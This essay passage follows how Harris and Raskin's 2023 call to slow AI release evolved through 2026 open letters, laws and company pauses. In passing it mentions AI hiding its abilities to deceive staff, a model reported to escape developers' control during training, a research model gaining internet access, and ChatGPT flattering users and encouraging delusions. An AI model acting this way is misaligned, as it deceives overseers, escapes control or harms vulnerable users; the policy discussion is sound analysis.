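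Other signatories had much looser reasons. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. But the interviewees shared a belief that AI was moving too fast, and they wanted to alert regulators and the public or, as Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia put it, to give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Harris and Raskin had described many of the same worries in the talk, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

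A signature was therefore weak evidence that someone wanted exactly what the letter said. But Struckman and Kupiec's sample was small, while the letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the people who answered their emails may have been the ones with reservations to explain. They also don't report on Harris or Raskin by name, so their interviews show only that a person could sign without wanting a halt to training. Some signatories also tried to withdraw. According to OODA Loop, Ken Holstein, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who studies how people use computers, asked the institute to remove his name a day later, when scientists began to argue about which demands were best. Harris and Raskin were still on the institute's list of prominent signatories in May.

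That month Harris also used stronger language than he had in March. The Daily Beast reports that in an interview of more than an hour with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, he compared consumer products such as ChatGPT to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, a source of power that its bearer has to destroy. When Beck suggested, "Throw it in the volcano," Harris heartily agreed and repeated the line. He also said that he would have refused a cure for his late mother's cancer if AI had released "some demon into the world" along with it. The article is hostile, and its choice of quotations reflects that. The volcano line was also a joke, not a policy proposal. But the image is about getting rid of a technology, so a listener had some basis for thinking that Harris wanted to stop AI, though it would still be wrong to attribute that wish to the talk.

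Beck's own presentation also encouraged people to merge the demand with the pause letter. In a garbled version of his programme notes reposted by AIPressRoom, Harris warns that everyone will lose unless every major player hits the brakes quickly. Just below is a link on how to stop "godlike AI". Harris presumably had no say in the link, but "the brakes" could mean a slower release, a pause in training or a complete stop.

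In August 2023 the radio host Hugh Hewitt complained to Harris that his presentations all seemed to lead towards regulation without being specific about it, and asked whether he had anything in mind. Harris replied that in March "we did not have a solution at all", according to the transcript, Hewitt's *Technologist Tristan Harris On "The Social Dilemma"* (2023). In March he had told his audience that slowing public release was the step that would help the most, but he left this out of his account of the talk. Later in the interview he called for international controls and described tests that were supposed to make a company pause a training run if a model showed dangerous abilities. He wondered whether the companies had any plan for doing so. The public release of ever more capable models still worried him, but he no longer singled it out. Anyone who wanted to know what he was asking for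 could find a more definite answer in the pause letter.

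## What became of the distinction, 2024 to 2026

Harris and Raskin still want companies to show that AI products are safe before selling them. Since 2025 they have also asked for limits on what companies may build, a subject the talk did not address.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, much shorter than the pause letter. Nolan (2025) covered it on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that companies can build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public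 support for it.

Harris signed the statement discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The post reproduces Harris's comment that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something vastly smarter than itself that it cannot control. It is unclear whether Raskin signed.

This ban would forbid a company to build a superintelligence even if it kept the system on its own computers, which the 2023 release demand would have allowed. Companies could still train and sell anything weaker, so the ban is narrower than the pause letter, which would have stopped all training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Mowshowitz, who also signed, notes that people who think superintelligence is far off should expect the ban to change very little for years.

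Some readers again mistook a limited request for a general one. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to Mowshowitz. Stuart Russell instead understated the request. In a comment printed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the text he had signed calls for a prohibition.

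Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House earlier that year, made a better argument. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had wanted nobody ever to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that someone must first prove it safe, because he could not see how research would go on in practice. Harris had set a similar condition in 2023, but for release, when a maker can run experiments on a finished model that does not exist before development. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe anyway, and that the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what evidence could show that the risk is acceptable before anyone has built the system.

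### What Harris and Raskin have asked for since

Harris made both demands that autumn in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025). He said people would want to be able to refuse to build some kinds of superintelligent AI, and his condition about scientific consensus was almost the same as the statement's. But when a listener asked whether an AI might already be hiding its abilities, he answered that companies probably shouldn't be "racing to release increasingly powerful AI systems" before they knew. An AI that hides its abilities could also deceive the staff who use it before release, so delaying release would address only part of that danger.

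In the same episode he explained how releasing one model helps a company train the next. The company launches an impressive model, attracts millions of users and shows the numbers to investors. It spends the investors' money on engineers and data centres, collects training data from the users, and trains the next model. The talk had left it mostly implicit that slowing releases would also slow training.

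In March 2026 Harris endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles from a coalition that included unions, churches and campaign groups. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names him and Glenn Beck among the endorsers but does not mention Raskin. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed.

The coalition asks for different controls on different systems. Chatbots, like drugs, would have to pass tests for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before release. If it was not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, it would need an independent review before development, and the reviewers could forbid it. The signatories would prohibit superintelligence on much the same conditions as in the October statement.

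This is more precise than "selectively" in the talk. But a reviewer would have to judge before training how autonomous a system would be. Later in 2026 Raskin said that Anthropic had not trained its Mythos model to be the world's best hacker and that the ability had emerged from its general training. A reviewer who saw only the plans for such a model might well have approved it.

Harris and Raskin also appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its director, who is about to become a father, asks people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said that *The Day After* had inspired the documentary, and that the alternative to foresight was a "Chernobyl", a disaster that forces governments to act. In 2023 Raskin had wanted to copy the television debate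 that followed *The Day After*, but three years later he and Harris hoped to repeat the effect of that film by making sure everyone knew that everyone else had seen the danger. Harris said the documentary does not settle how to reach a better future.

He was more specific in a March 2026 interview with the podcast The Great Simplification. He wanted a treaty or other global guardrails on levels of AI that people could lose control over. He also wanted to change the balance of spending, citing Stuart Russell's estimate that about 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe. "We're not advocating no AI," he said, and called his position "pro steering". These demands concern development. But he also repeated the talk's argument for slower release, complaining that companies were making governments and businesses dependent on AI before anyone knew how to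 make it safe.

Harris also regretted that AI had not stayed with a single careful project. He said that Google DeepMind had no credible rival around 2011, and that it might have done its research privately, told governments in advance and grown into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In 2023 he had objected to "five people at five companies" deciding everyone's future. A single project would have left that power with one company, although he imagined it sharing the benefits with the world.

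The Center for Humane Technology published its own programme, *The AI Roadmap*, in spring 2026. Its page for people who have seen the film is closest to the talk. There the Center says that products need testing "before they reach billions of people" and that the burden of proof is on the builder. In the accompanying podcast, *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the Center's policy director, Camille Carlton, wants companies to demonstrate safety before they sell a product. Harris proposes a "No HAL 9000 law", named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It would forbid companies to ship AI into sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that people can control it.

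The Roadmap also has a principle on international limits that goes beyond release. In it, the Center for Humane Technology complains that nothing restrains "when and how AI should be built and used". But the Center's *AI Legislative Guide*, written for American lawmakers, recommends mandatory testing before deployment, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and liability for makers. The guide objects that companies develop powerful systems "in secret, without oversight", but proposes no limit on training. The Center has also endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would make companies liable for defective AI products.

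The demand now covers development as well as release. In domestic law the Center still concentrates on products, and it seeks to limit what companies build mainly through international agreement. This division is politically sensible, since a senator can more easily defend a safety test for chatbots than a ban on training that a rival country might ignore. But the Center's most detailed proposals are therefore the ones that least address the dangers Harris now calls existential.

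Raskin has changed his emphasis more. In a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *The race no one can win*, he described two ways to fail. If everyone gets powerful AI, anyone can attack hospitals or water systems. If a few companies or governments keep it to themselves, they gain more power than any group in history has willingly given up. Slower release makes the second danger worse, and Raskin offered no worked-out solution beyond binding power to responsibility.

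Raskin applied this view to Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 the company announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. By Raskin's count, it gave the model to about 40 companies so that they could repair their systems first. This was close to what the talk had asked for, and he thought Anthropic had done "a reasonable job". But he complained that these companies were all private and that governments, including Europe's, had no access. He thought better of the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind than of their rivals because, by his account, both say it would be much better to move at half the present speed or less if there were enough of a consensus.

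### Laws that mostly begin at release

Governments have largely adopted the distinction that Harris drew in 2023, though probably not because of him. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. A company's use of a general-purpose model is also exempt from the rules for such models if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

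The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also regulates training in one respect, by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass a set amount of computation. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval to train or release the model, so the Act only partly reverses the burden of proof.

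China's 2023 rules make a similar distinction by exempting AI that is not offered to the public. The exemption covers organisations that use the technology internally as well as those that only study it, so a Chinese company can give its engineers a model that it could not yet offer to customers.

The United States adopted pre-release checks later and less openly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing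 System*, described the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass.

This is a stronger restriction on release than Harris asked for in 2023, when he wanted companies to negotiate among themselves. It does not limit training, and a company can presumably use a model internally while officials examine it.

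California has gone further on internal deployment. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, wants more oversight of this kind at the national level. After the agent incidents of 2026, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and "greater visibility into internal deployments". These measures would let officials see what happens before a model's release without necessarily slowing the release.

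### How companies separated the pauses

In 2026 people inside the companies also began to argue about the speed of development itself. In July, laboratory staff published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed restricting both release and development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he wanted an agreement with China that would require tests before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model does what people intend), and would set a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. A rule about release could not limit that automation, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either.

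OpenAI later paused some of its research, which the talk had not sought to slow. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In 2023 Harris had treated everything before release as research, whereas OpenAI now treats giving a model to thousands of employees as a separate step with its own risks.

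Anthropic combined delays to training, general release and the use of new models in research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

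The reasons for delaying a release differ from the reasons for delaying training because the dangers are different. A filter that stops customers from misusing a model has little bearing on whether the model is safe to train, and better laboratory security does not stop a paying customer from asking for help with a crime. If Anthropic had held back only its products, it could still have started the next training run on schedule.

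A pause in training does not necessarily slow AI development much either. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies keep working during the pause, and Anthropic continues smaller-scale research. Harris's argument that no single company can leave the race applies to training at least as well as to release.

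Google had already learned before the talk that holding back a release protects the public only until a competitor launches. In the *Masters of Scale* interview, Raskin said that Google had held back a system as good as ChatGPT or better, and that OpenAI had rushed out its own because it heard Anthropic might release one.

### Harm before release and after it

In 2026, AI models that companies had not released, or were still testing, caused harm outside those companies. Slowing public release does not prevent this kind of harm, and it may increase the risk if a company keeps a more powerful model for its own staff and monitors it less carefully than it would a product. Raskin's own examples in the *Masters of Scale* interview included a model that he said had escaped its developers' control during training at Alibaba.

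Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the year's incidents support it.

The harms Harris described in 2023 have persisted, though, and they depend on public release. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.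 OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

The Center's staff advised in lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer, aged 14, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, and of Adam Raine, aged 16, who had confided in ChatGPT. The Center's guide for lawmakers cites OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania, psychosis or other mental health emergencies each week. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and the estimate does not show how many ChatGPT made worse. But ChatGPT could affect them only because OpenAI had released it to the public.

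Better testing before release could have prevented some harm of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. It had launched the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. A rule that put the burden of proof on OpenAI would have given the testers' doubts more weight.

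Other harms develop over months of conversation, and a tester who spends an afternoon with a chatbot will probably miss them. To find them before release, a company would have to follow volunteers for a long time, as drug makers do, and compare them with people who did not use the product. The Pro-Human declaration's comparison with drugs suggests such trials, but the declaration does not say how long they should last or whether a company would have to start again each time it changed the model.
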